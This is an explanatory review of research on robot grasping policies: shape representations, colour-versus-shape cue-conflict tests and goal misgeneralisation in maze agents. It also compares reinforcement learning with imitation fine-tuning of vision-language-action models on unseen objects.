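### Which description of shape helps?

*Efficient Representations of Object Geometry for Reinforcement Learning of Interactive Grasping Policies* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2022) compares several descriptions of object geometry on one task, lifting 78 household objects with a simulated arm and hand. The simplest description gives only the object's centre of mass. A *signed distance* is the distance from each fingertip to the object's surface, negative for points inside the object. A *superquadric* is a shape defined by 11 adjustable numbers, and it can approximate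 boxes, cylinders and spheres.

| description | all 78 objects | dice | plate | knife | steps to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre of mass | 95% | 65% | 74% | 77% | 550 million |
| signed distances | 96% | 85% | 95% | 81% | 276 million |
| bounding box | 97% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 274 million |
| superquadric | 96% | 94% | 95% | 85% | 436 million |
| 32 points | 92% | 55% | 50% | 71% | 474 million |
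| 128 points | 97% | 86% | 94% | 90% | 232 million |
| 512 points | 95% | 60% | 94% | 79% | 277 million |

The best descriptions improved the average by only two percentage points, about as much as results varied between three training runs. The gains were much larger for small, flat or long objects. With a bounding box instead of the centre of mass, success rose by 30 points on the dice and 19 on the plate and the knife, though the centre-of-mass score for the dice varied widely between runs. A bounding box describes little more than an object's size and proportions, so these seem to be most of what the policy needed for lifting.

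More detailed shape information did not always help. A superquadric can describe boxes and many other shapes, but a poor fit can give the policy inaccurate shape information. A cloud of 32 points was worse than no shape information, and 512 points were worse than 128 on the dice and the knife.

The policies trained on all 78 objects, so these figures do not measure generalisation. The ranking could change on new objects. In the stacking study, for example, an expert given exact shape parameters did worse on new blocks than a student that used cameras.

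In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated gripper to choose a grasp from 128 points. They trained it on 451 objects from 57 families and tested it on objects from 24 other families. A policy that imitated an existing grasp generator lifted 58.6% of the unseen objects when they lay flat. Training that policy further with reinforcement learning raised the rate to 83.1%.

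After adding 58 human demonstrations for grasps that RL kept failing, success on other poses and variants of the demonstrated objects was 33.6%, compared with 23.2% for RL alone. Part of that difference comes from having chosen cases that RL had failed. The demonstrations made no significant difference on the unseen object families.

### Why these policies cannot follow a colour word

A robot policy that receives only geometry can't tell a red cube from a blue cube of the same size. Swapping the cubes leaves its input unchanged, so when asked for the red one it can only guess, however well it was trained. On the two-object test with an even mix of distractors, it can't score above the 75% floor.

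The same problem occurs with real objects. In *A Benchmark Grocery Dataset of Realworld Point Clouds From Single View* (2024), classifiers that used geometry alone confused red, orange, yellow and green peppers, while classifiers that also used colour distinguished them much better.

Adding colour to each point removes the restriction. In *PolarNet*, Chen, Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained policies by imitation on ten simulated tasks, with and without colour in the point cloud. Colour raised average success from 72.1% to 91.3%. Almost all of the gain came from three tasks, where success rose from 26–44% to at least 94%. On the other seven, it changed by less than five percentage points. But a policy that receives colour can again fail when it encounters an unfamiliar one.

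The alternative is to choose the object before the policy acts. In a sorting test, Unni Krishnan and colleagues used the simulator's labels to separate the objects and gave the grasping policy points from only one object. A real robot would need a vision system to separate them. If someone asked for the red cube, the vision system would have to find it, so a test on held-out colours would measure that system rather than the grasping policy.

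## Does the policy follow colour or shape? Tests that separate the two

A policy that receives camera images can use colour, shape or both, and success on held-out objects often doesn't show which. Suppose a robot arm is trained with RL to pick up a yellow cube and leave a black prism alone. In a test with a yellow cylinder beside the prism, it picks up the cylinder 95% of the time. It may have learned to pick up yellow objects, or to pick up anything except the prism. Either rule would earn full reward in training and a high score on the test.

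A *cue-conflict test* makes two features that agreed in training point to different objects. After training on a yellow cube, for example, the arm would face a yellow cylinder and a blue cube. A policy that relies on colour should take the cylinder, and one that relies on shape should take the cube. Neither choice is an error, because the training reward never distinguished "yellow" from "cube". The test therefore measures which object the policy chooses more often, rather than a success rate.

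### A made-up word for a black pencil

The test comes from developmental psychology, where researchers found that young children tend to assume a new word refers to an object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, adapted it for an RL agent that walked up to one of two objects in a simulated room. Along with ordinary colour or shape words, the agent learned invented words such as "dax", which always meant a black pencil. Black things and pencils appeared nowhere else in training. The agent then heard "dax" and had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. Blue things and forks were also new to it, so neither object had a familiar second feature.

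Agents that had learned eight colour words chose by colour, whether they had also learned eight shape words or none. Only an agent with 20 shape words and no colour words showed a clear preference for shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to use because the camera image contains it directly, whereas the network has to compute shape from many pixels. But the result with 20 shape words suggests that the words an agent learns in training can outweigh this advantage.

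### The yellow gem and the red line

Manipulation studies with RL lack an equivalent experiment, and the most detailed evidence comes from a maze navigation task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in mazes that changed each episode. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to it.

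If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, this is *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent still finds its way through unfamiliar mazes but heads for the wrong thing. A robot arm that neatly picks up the wrong block makes the same kind of error. In a *capability failure*, the agent does nothing sensible at all, as when an arm closes its gripper on air.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by asking what would best explain a path $\tau$ that the agent took. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it was following some policy $d$ with no goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

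$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the agent's paths. The same calculation can estimate which reward the agent appears to pursue, such as reaching yellow things.

The problem arises only when training is varied enough to produce a capable agent and a second goal matches the intended one in training but not in the test. Even a little variation of the right kind can help. In a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, agents learned to run right and often missed a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made them miss it much less often. In a maze where the goal was cheese near the top right corner,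 agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area.

### A thousand retrained agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce the gem result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found a weakness in it. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the red line about half the time and the gem only 20% of the time. So in many trials the agent could not choose between the gem and the line, because the line was missing from its input. The original red line also contained a few yellow pixels.

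The researchers built a simpler maze to remove these faults. It was always five squares by five, had no dead ends, and used pure colours and redrawn objects that stayed visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes of graphics processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes.

In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent then faced 1,000 new mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several had no preference and still moved efficiently.

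When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents now chose the line, while others still chose the gem. All of them were trained with the same recipe, so a researcher who had trained only one could have concluded that RL produces a preference for colour or for shape, depending on the seed.

### Why 80% counts as a full preference

An agent heading for one object sometimes runs into the other first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by making one of the two objects invisible, and found that agents stepped on it first in about 20% of episodes. An agent should therefore reach the gem first in about 80% of episodes if it pursues only the gem, and in about 20% if it pursues only the line.

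The baseline changes how to read scores in between. Suppose an agent heads for the gem in a fraction $p$ of episodes and for the line in the rest, and bumps into the other object first with probability $b$. It reaches the gem first at the rate

$$r = p(1-b) + (1-p)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{r-b}{1-2b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$, a score of 65% means the agent headed for the gem in 75% of episodes. Without the baseline, a score of 80% would look like only a partial preference for colour.

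Some agents trained on a red line scored above 80%, reaching it before a blue or green line more often than the baseline. They seem to have avoided the other line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest they may have treated it as a wall.

### When a preference for shape is really a preference for a channel

Of an image's three colour channels (red, green and blue), pure yellow fills the first two and leaves the third empty. On a black background, the objects therefore appear like this in each channel:

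| object | red channel | green channel | blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line (training target) | line | line | nothing |
| yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training favours none of these options. If an agent uses only the red channel, a red line looks exactly like its training target. It may well choose the red line over the yellow gem, which would lead an observer to conclude that it follows shape. But a green line is invisible in the red channel, so the same agent would go to the gem instead. An agent that recognised lines in any colour would choose the line both times.

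Shape may still help such an agent choose between two objects that are equally bright in its channel. The observer is wrong to see a conflict between colour and shape, because in the red channel the red line matches the training target in both brightness and shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the explanation with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. Each agent chose between a red line and a green line, which have the same shape, so any preference had to come from colour. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as expected if they used the green channel. In a regression, the preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the agents' apparent choice between colour and shape ($R^2 = 0.56$).

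That leaves 44% unexplained, and some agents don't fit the account at all. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned to recognise lines. A hundred other agents, trained on a red line, could use only the red channel, in which a yellow line is identical to their target. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of them pursued the gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain.

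Camera images rarely contain such pure colours, and a robot's encoder may combine the channels early. But a test of a robot policy can still miss the feature the policy uses if the test is built around human categories such as "yellow" and "line".

### One agent in 512

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only Agent-439, named after its random seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while moving efficiently. Another agent performed worse than one moving at random when both lines were a single pure colour.

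Agent-439's preference was consistent over 1,000 mazes, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of testing. But searching so many agents and tests will usually find some oddities, and their true frequency is hard to estimate from one case. If it is one in 512, a study with five seeds would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent, and a study with 100 seeds about an 18% chance.

Image classifiers vary in a similar way. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to train 15 networks that differed only in their random seeds. On average, the networks matched an object with another of the same shape, rather than the same colour, 63% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across networks. Their classification accuracy was almost the same and did not predict how strongly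 they preferred shape. A second network trained on the outputs of one of these networks inherited its preference, so a robot policy with a frozen encoder might also inherit its encoder's preference.

### Colour and size changes on real robots

Manipulation benchmarks usually change one property at a time, which can show that a change disrupts a policy but not whether the policy would follow colour or shape when the two conflict. Two of the most detailed benchmarks test policies trained by imitation, so their results can only suggest what to look for in policies trained with RL.

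Gao and colleagues report every condition of their taxonomy study separately, with five trials per cell. The rows below cover all their changes to object colour, size and shape for the three main models, OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0:

| task and change | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carrot onto plate** | 3/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| orange plate | 2/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| baby carrot | 0/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
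| **knife onto plate** | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| orange plate | 2/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| smaller knife | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| **pink plate into sink** | 3/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| grey plate | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| red bowl instead of plate | 0/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| **pot turned upright** | 3/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| thinner, taller metal pot | 3/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |

Across the three models combined, success fell from 38 of 45 trials to 31 of 45 when only the colour changed, and from 51 of 60 to 14 of 60 when the size or shape was new. Individual cells have too few trials to support much of a conclusion on their own.

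The data don't support the conclusion that these policies follow shape and ignore colour. Two of the three colour changes affect the plate that receives the object, not the object the robot picks up. A baby carrot is also harder to grasp, so a policy could recognise it and still fail. Gao and colleagues kept the starting positions in each base task as constant as they could, so a policy might also have reached for the usual place whatever colour the object was.

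Coping with a new colour also does not mean a policy can identify an object by its colour. When the instruction was to put "the orange object" on the plate, OpenVLA moved the carrot in four of five trials, and the other two models each did so in two of five. When the instruction described the knife as "the gray and green object" or the plate as "the pink object", all three models failed every time.

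### COLOSSEUM

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, found almost the opposite pattern. Object colour was among the changes that reduced success most, while object size mattered less. Their simulated benchmark has 20 tasks and 14 kinds of change, including object colour, texture and size. Four of the five models they tested learned by behaviour cloning from 100 demonstrations per task, and the fifth used large pretrained models without training on the tasks. Each test set had 25 episodes, and each trained model had a single training seed.

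The contrast was sharper on a real arm. PerAct, a model trained on five demonstrations for each of four tasks, had its success fall by 82.6% when the handled object changed colour and rise by 4.3% when it changed size. Both figures appear to be relative changes, since they match 19/23 and 1/23, so the gain with a new size could be just one extra success for every 23.

Pretraining is one likely reason for the difference between the two studies. Pumacay and colleagues point out that PerAct learns its encoder from scratch, so a few demonstrations give it little exposure to other colours. The three models in the taxonomy study were pretrained on large image collections.

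The changes also differed in strength. In simulation, COLOSSEUM scales the ball in its basketball task by up to 25% and the object in its hockey task by only 5%, while its colours come from a set of 20 and can be very different from the original. A baby carrot is a much bigger change in size than 5%. Neither study matched the strength of its colour and size changes, so neither can establish which property matters more in general. COLOSSEUM also rescales objects but does not test new shapes.

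### Criticism of cue-conflict scores

The best-known cue-conflict test for image models sets shape against texture, the fine surface pattern of an object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. If a model names the shape $n_s$ times and the texture $n_t$ times, its shape bias is

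$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Kim, Lee and colleagues identified several problems with this measure in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026). The program that combines the images does not cleanly separate shape from texture, so outlines remain visible in the texture. It also doesn't control their relative strength, and one often overwhelms the other. People shown these images agreed well about the shapes (a score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29).

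One weakness of the formula is that it gives the same shape bias to a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. Finally, the test considers only a small set of possible answers. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" but the list contains only cats and dogs, the test counts its second choice.

The first problem mostly doesn't arise with robots, because an experimenter can paint a cube blue without leaving any trace of a cylinder. But a similar problem can occur when two colours that look different to people overlap in a colour channel, as happened with the maze agents.

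The problem of unequal cue strength applies fully to tests of colour against shape. A line that vanishes from half the images is an extreme case, but a dull colour or a subtle difference in shape could have a similar effect. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that shape bias increased in every model tested as the background texture became less prominent. Ritter and colleagues' results also depended on the objects. One network preferred shape in 68% of cases on one set of photographs and 97% on another.

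The ratio has the same weakness when used for robots. A policy that touches an object in only 10 of 100 trials, choosing by shape in eight and by colour in two, would score the same as one that chooses by shape in 80 trials and by colour in 20. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this by plotting each agent's preference against the number of steps it needed, which was about four for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. The restricted list matters less for a robot, as long as the experimenter counts the trials in which it chooses neither object.

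Even a sound measure of shape bias may not predict how well a robot copes with visual changes. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) trained policies by imitation in simulation on top of 15 frozen image encoders, then changed the lighting, textures and distractors. Among encoders of the older ResNet type, those with more shape bias tended to give more robust policies. Shape bias had little relation to robustness among vision transformers, a newer type, where how well the encoder's attention picked out whole objects predicted robustness much better.

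### A conflict test for a robot arm

A test on a robot arm could use the maze controls and address these criticisms. The policy would be trained by RL in simulation to pick up a yellow cube and leave a black prism alone, with both objects placed randomly on a grey table. Yellow is a useful target colour because it appears in both the red and green channels, so tests with red and green cubes can show which channel the policy uses. The cube and the test cylinder should have the same width and weight and be equally easy for the gripper to hold.

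| test scene | what it measures |
|---|---|
| yellow cube and black prism | whether the policy still performs the trained task |
| yellow cube and blue cube | whether it responds to colour |
| yellow cube and yellow cylinder | whether it responds to shape |
| yellow cylinder and blue cube | conflict, with no shared channel |
| yellow cylinder and red cube | conflict, with the red channel shared |
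| yellow cylinder and green cube | conflict, with the green channel shared |
| red cube and green cube | preference for a channel when shape is equal |

The second and third scenes test whether the features are about equally easy to detect. If a policy picks the yellow cube over the blue one 95% of the time but treats the yellow cube and yellow cylinder alike, its choice of the yellow cylinder over the blue cube shows only that it doesn't distinguish the shapes.

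The scoring should separate choosing an object from lifting it. *ManipScope* records the first object that the robot moves by at least 5 cm, which excludes light accidental touches. In its tests, 84.6% of failed episodes involved moving a distractor. A success rate alone would not distinguish these failures from dropping the right object. The benchmark also swaps the objects' positions and repeats the trial. An arm that always goes left will choose the cylinder in exactly half the trials, like an arm with no preference, but only the first will choose the same side in every swapped pair.

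The experimenter must measure the baseline $b$ separately, as in the maze. In simulation, they can hide one object from the camera while leaving it solid, then count how often the arm accidentally moves it before the visible one. An arm that reaches from above will probably hit the second object in far fewer than 20% of trials, so a full preference would give a rate closer to 100%.

The number of seeds matters more than the number of trials per policy. If five policies trained with different seeds all follow colour, up to 45% of policies from the same recipe could still behave differently, at 95% confidence. If 30 policies all follow colour, the limit falls to about 10%. Ruling out behaviour as rare as one in 512 would take about 1,500 policies. Thirty policies with 100 swapped pairs per scene is a reasonable compromise, at 42,000 short simulated episodes in total.

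The results then have fairly distinct readings:

| result | most likely reading |
|---|---|
| takes the yellow cylinder in all three conflicts | the policy follows colour |
| takes the cube in all three conflicts | the policy follows shape |
| takes the red cube, but the cylinder over the green and blue cubes | it relies on the red channel |
| takes the green cube, but the cylinder over the red and blue cubes | it relies on the green channel |
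| chooses evenly, whichever side the objects are on | it has no preference, or has only learned to avoid the prism |
| chooses the same side after each swap | it follows position |
| often takes neither object | it may need colour and shape together, or the new objects disrupt it |
| different seeds give different results | the training left the choice open |

In the last case, an average would be misleading. If half the policies always follow colour and half always follow shape, the average rate of following colour is 50%, although none of the policies is indifferent. The experimenter should report how many policies fall into each row.

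When the policy is a VLA, the instruction should not mention "yellow" or "cube", or the test will measure how well the policy understands those words. The test should also use several pretrained models as well as several seeds, because retraining from the same pretrained model may produce too little variety. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that VLAs' tendency to follow a visual cue from training, even when the instruction contradicts it, varied substantially between pretrained models.

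An experimenter cannot run 42,000 episodes on a real arm, but can repeat the conflict scenes with a few policies from each row of the results. The experimenter should pick those policies at random, because the ones with the highest training scores may differ from the rest in whether they follow colour or shape.

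## Reinforcement learning against imitation on nine unseen objects

The VLAs in the taxonomy study learned by imitation. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, by Jijia Liu, Feng Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University, tests whether RL does better. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model OpenVLA by imitation and another by RL, then tested both on nine objects not used in fine-tuning.

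### One model, fine-tuned twice

In the training task, a simulated arm must put the object named in the instruction onto a plate. At each step, OpenVLA receives the instruction and one camera image, with no memory of earlier images. It outputs tokens, each standing for a small range of values for one part of the movement. Fine-tuning uses LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

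Training used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, and varied the starting positions of the object and plate. Fifteen tests then changed these conditions. Five *vision* tests used new tables or added textures or noise to the image. Seven *semantics* tests changed the objects, the receptacles or the wording of the instruction, and three *execution* tests changed the starting positions or moved the object partway through an attempt.

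The imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. Liu and colleagues found that imitation had stopped improving by that number.

The RL version began with a *warm-up*, a short round of imitation on 140 demonstrations. The reward is sparse, given only for grasping and placing the correct object, so a policy that never grasps anything gets no reward to learn from. The warm-up roughly halved the practice steps RL needed. The policy earns reward only when it makes progress, so it can't collect more by holding the object in the air until the attempt ends.

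### How PPO changes the policy

The RL algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). The policy makes a batch of attempts, and the *advantage* $\hat A_t$ of the action at step $t$ is how much better things went than the critic expected. PPO then compares the action's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that made the attempt:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)},$$

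where $o_t$ is the image and instruction, and $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. A common setting is $\epsilon = 0.2$. If the old policy gave an action a 10% probability and the action turned out well, the objective rewards raising that probability only as far as 12%. If the action turned out badly, the objective rewards lowering it only as far as 8%. The change is limited because the advantages come from the old policy's attempts and become unreliable once the new policy behaves very differently.

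Taking the minimum lets training correct an update that went the wrong way. Suppose the probability of a good action has dropped from 10% to 5%, a ratio of 0.5. Clipping alone would replace this ratio with 0.8, a constant, so there would be no gradient to correct the drop. The minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can raise the probability again.

Liu and colleagues had the critic share OpenVLA's network instead of giving it a separate one, which cut memory use by 45% and made training 53% faster. They also found that PPO consistently did better than GRPO and DPO, two RL algorithms that are popular for language models.

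### The scores

| test | imitation | RL | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| training objects | 78.1% | 93.8% | 15.7 pp |
| one unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 26.1 pp |
| two unseen objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 28.1 pp |

RL was ahead on the training objects and further ahead on the new ones. With a single unseen object, the relative drops are

$$\frac{0.453-0.781}{0.781} = -42\%, \qquad \frac{0.714-0.938}{0.938} = -24\%.$$

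The generalisation gaps are closer together, at 32.8 percentage points for imitation and 22.4 for RL. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) followed the benchmark's protocol of 64 episodes per test with each of three random seeds, for a total of 192. If the original rates are based on the same number of episodes, the margin of error is about ±10 points for RL's 26-point advantage on unseen objects and about ±12 for the 10-point difference between the gaps. RL therefore clearly succeeds more often on these nine objects. It is less certain that RL loses fewer points when moving to them, although the difference in relative drops is too large to attribute easily to chance. These margins don't account for the choice of objects, and another nine test objects or another sixteen training objects could give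 a different result.

With two unseen objects on the table, the policy also has to choose the one named in the instruction. If it ignored the name, it would succeed about half as often as with one object, or 36% of the time for RL and 23% for imitation. Both policies did better. Assuming the second object affects only the choice, the RL policy chose correctly in about 0.578/0.714 = 81% of attempts and the imitation policy in about 66%, though the imitation figure is uncertain enough to be compatible with guessing. These estimates are rough because a second object can also get in the gripper's way.

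### Losing the object after the grasp

The RL policy grasped the unseen object in 87.5% of attempts and finished the task in 71.4%. In 16.1% of attempts it grasped the object but did not finish, which accounts for more than half of its failures.

The policy sometimes failed on training objects too, so comparing against them gives a fairer idea of what the new objects changed. It can't place an object without grasping it, so its grasp rate on training objects was between 93.8% and 100%. The drop in grasping can therefore account for 6.3 to 12.5 of the 22.4 percentage points the policy lost on unseen objects. The other 9.9 to 16.1 points, or 44% to 72% of the loss, came from failures later in the attempt.

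In one example video on the project page, the RL policy grasps an unseen object and then drops it off the table. The imitation policy often "sticks", closing its gripper on the object and then stopping. In a video with two unseen objects, the RL policy puts the wrong one on the plate. A few videos can't show how common each failure was. Dropping an object suggests a poor grip, whereas stopping suggests that the policy has not learned how to continue when an unfamiliar object fills the gripper. We could learn a good deal about how new shapes affect the policy by counting how often each happens.

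### Were the vision tests a tie?

Liu and colleagues conclude that RL helps a lot with execution and moderately with semantics, but performs on par with imitation in vision. Their tables support the vision claim only in that the two methods lost similar fractions of their scores on the training task. RL still had the higher success rate in all five vision tests, so it would have been the better choice for a robot with a new table.

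In their reproduction, Poyarkov and colleagues stopped imitation training early, after 7,500 steps on 2,000 demonstrations, compared with 60,000 steps on 16,000 demonstrations in the original. The resulting policy was better than the published one. It scored 82% on the training task and averaged 74% across the vision tests, while their RL policy scored 92% and 76%. The two policies were now nearly tied on the vision tests, but the relative drop from the training task was larger for RL (17%) than for imitation (10%).

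The original imitation policy was therefore probably not the best possible with imitation, and overtraining may explain part of its deficit on unseen objects. But the early-stopped policy still averaged only 60% on the semantics tests, compared with 75% for RL. Poyarkov and colleagues don't report the early-stopped policy's score on unseen objects separately, so it is unclear how much of RL's 26-point advantage there would remain against it.

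### Half the practice

Poyarkov and colleagues reproduced the baselines in order to combine the two methods. Plain PPO needs about two million steps of practice, or 25,000 attempts of 80 steps. They asked whether the imitation policy could shorten this by acting as a guide. Their most successful version adds a penalty to PPO whenever the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the frozen imitation policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

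$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big).$$

The weight $\beta$ stays at 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps and shrinks to zero over the next 200,000, after which training continues with ordinary PPO. A second version copies the recorded demonstrations during RL instead, and a third simply starts PPO from the imitation policy.

| method | practice steps | training task | vision | semantics | execution |
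|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | none | 82% | 74% | 60% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| PPO started from imitation | 1 million | 87% | 78% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO with demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| PPO with imitation penalty | 1 million | 93% | 76% | 76% | 79% |

With the penalty, PPO matched the full run in half the steps. Starting from the imitation policy worked less well, even though it should have been a head start. The resulting policy did well on the vision tests but scored only 51% on execution, hardly better than imitation alone. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that RL cannot easily change how the arm moves once the added weights closely fit the demonstrations. They ran most configurations with two training seeds and some with one, so small differences in the table mean little.

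### Does the advantage depend on the starting model?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, ran a version of the same tests with two other VLAs, π0 and its successor π0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence. RL raised success everywhere, but it did not reduce the relative drop. The figures below average over vision, semantics and execution:

| starting model | imitation, training → shifted | relative drop | RL, training → shifted | relative drop |
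|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Poyarkov and colleagues) | 82% → 62% | −24% | 92% → 77% | −16% |
| π0 (Li and colleagues) | 40% → 21% | −47% | 66% → 36% | −46% |
| π0.5 (Li and colleagues) | 55% → 34% | −38% | 82% → 49% | −40% |

The comparison with OpenVLA isn't exact, because Li and colleagues' imitation policies were the starting models for RL and had not been trained to their limit. Even so, for π0 and π0.5, the higher scores under shifted conditions seem to come from better performance on the task in general.

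Results from RLinf, a software framework for training VLAs by RL, also suggest that the starting model matters. PPO brought OpenVLA to 96.1% on the training task and 78.3% on the semantics tests. It brought OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with a different fine-tuning recipe, to 97.7% on the training task but only 64.8% on semantics. OpenVLA-OFT had also started much lower on semantics, at 13% compared with 36% for OpenVLA. With GRPO instead of PPO, OpenVLA-OFT reached 94.1% on the training task and 45.5% on semantics. The three training-task scores were within four points of each other and gave almost no indication of the differences on semantics.

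### Why would trial and error help with new objects?

Liu and colleagues propose that learning by trial and error makes grasping depend less on the type of object. A demonstration shows one successful grasp of, say, a watering can, and a policy trained by imitation may associate that grasp with that object. A policy trained by reinforcement learning tries many grasps on many objects, fails often, and could settle on movements that work for most of them.

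The difference in results might also come from the amount of experience. The conference slides put 64,000 demonstrations at about 1.26 million steps, so 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 315,000 steps, a sixth of what a full PPO run collects. But imitation levelled off at 16,000 demonstrations, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. According to the slides, the more likely explanation is variety, since the RL policy's attempts covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper orientations than the demonstrations.

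Li and colleagues found something similar in π0 and π0.5. During RL, a policy's attempts became more alike overall, but its successful attempts became more varied. When they added a bonus for succeeding in an unusual way, average success under shifted conditions rose from 35.5% to 40.3% for π0 and from 48.6% to 51.9% for π0.5. But for π0.5, loosening PPO's upper clipping limit without the bonus gave 52.9%. Their measure of difference also compares what the model extracts from its camera images, so two attempts can count as different even if they use the same grasp.

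None of this tests the explanation about object type. A direct test would place different objects at the same position and orientation and record where the gripper closes. If Liu and colleagues are right, swapping the object should change the RL policy's grasp less than the imitation policy's. Their explanation also implies that the RL policy may lift an object without holding it securely, because its grasp depends little on shape. That would fit a policy that grasps 87.5% of unseen objects and then drops some of them, though drops have other possible causes.

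A second experiment could test whether the RL policy's advantage comes from learning from reward or from having varied examples. Researchers could record the policy's successful attempts on the 16 training objects, train a fresh OpenVLA to imitate them, and test it on the nine unseen ones. A score near 71% would mean that varied examples are enough, while a score near 45% would mean that something about learning from reward must matter.

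In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind with π0.5 on a real arm, though only with familiar objects. On picking and placing, the success rate was 69% for imitating ordinary simulated demonstrations, 75% for imitating an RL expert's attempts, and 81% for RL itself. On opening a drawer, the rates were 10%, 20% and 65%. Imitating the expert was a little better than imitating ordinary demonstrations on both tasks, but much worse than RL on the drawer.

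### What "unseen" means here

The nine unseen objects differ from the training objects in both shape and colour, and often in size. They include a champagne glass and a travel cup, while the training objects include a watering can and a bottle of barbecue sauce. As with the yellow cone, which was also new in both shape and colour, a failure could come from either property. In simulation, it would be easy to separate the two by testing the nine new shapes in the colours of training objects and the 16 training shapes in new colours.

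*CogACT* (2024), a study of an imitation-trained VLA, tests unseen colours, shapes and categories separately on a real robot, and reports especially good results for colours and shapes. The comparison between RL and imitation has no equivalent breakdown.

The nine objects are also "unseen" only in fine-tuning, since OpenVLA had already trained on web images and a large collection of robot demonstrations, which very likely included cups. The model's own paper, *OpenVLA* (2024), uses the word in the same way, counting an eggplant as an unseen object in one test because the fine-tuning demonstrations contained a carrot instead.

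Pretraining can make a large difference to how well a policy handles unseen objects. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared imitation-trained policies on real robots, with new objects in new positions. The pretrained π0 lost 19% of its success rate, while ACT, a smaller policy that learns from the task demonstrations alone, lost 88%. However, not all the pretrained policies did well. OpenVLA and another pretrained model succeeded only about 13% of the time on familiar objects and half as often on new ones.

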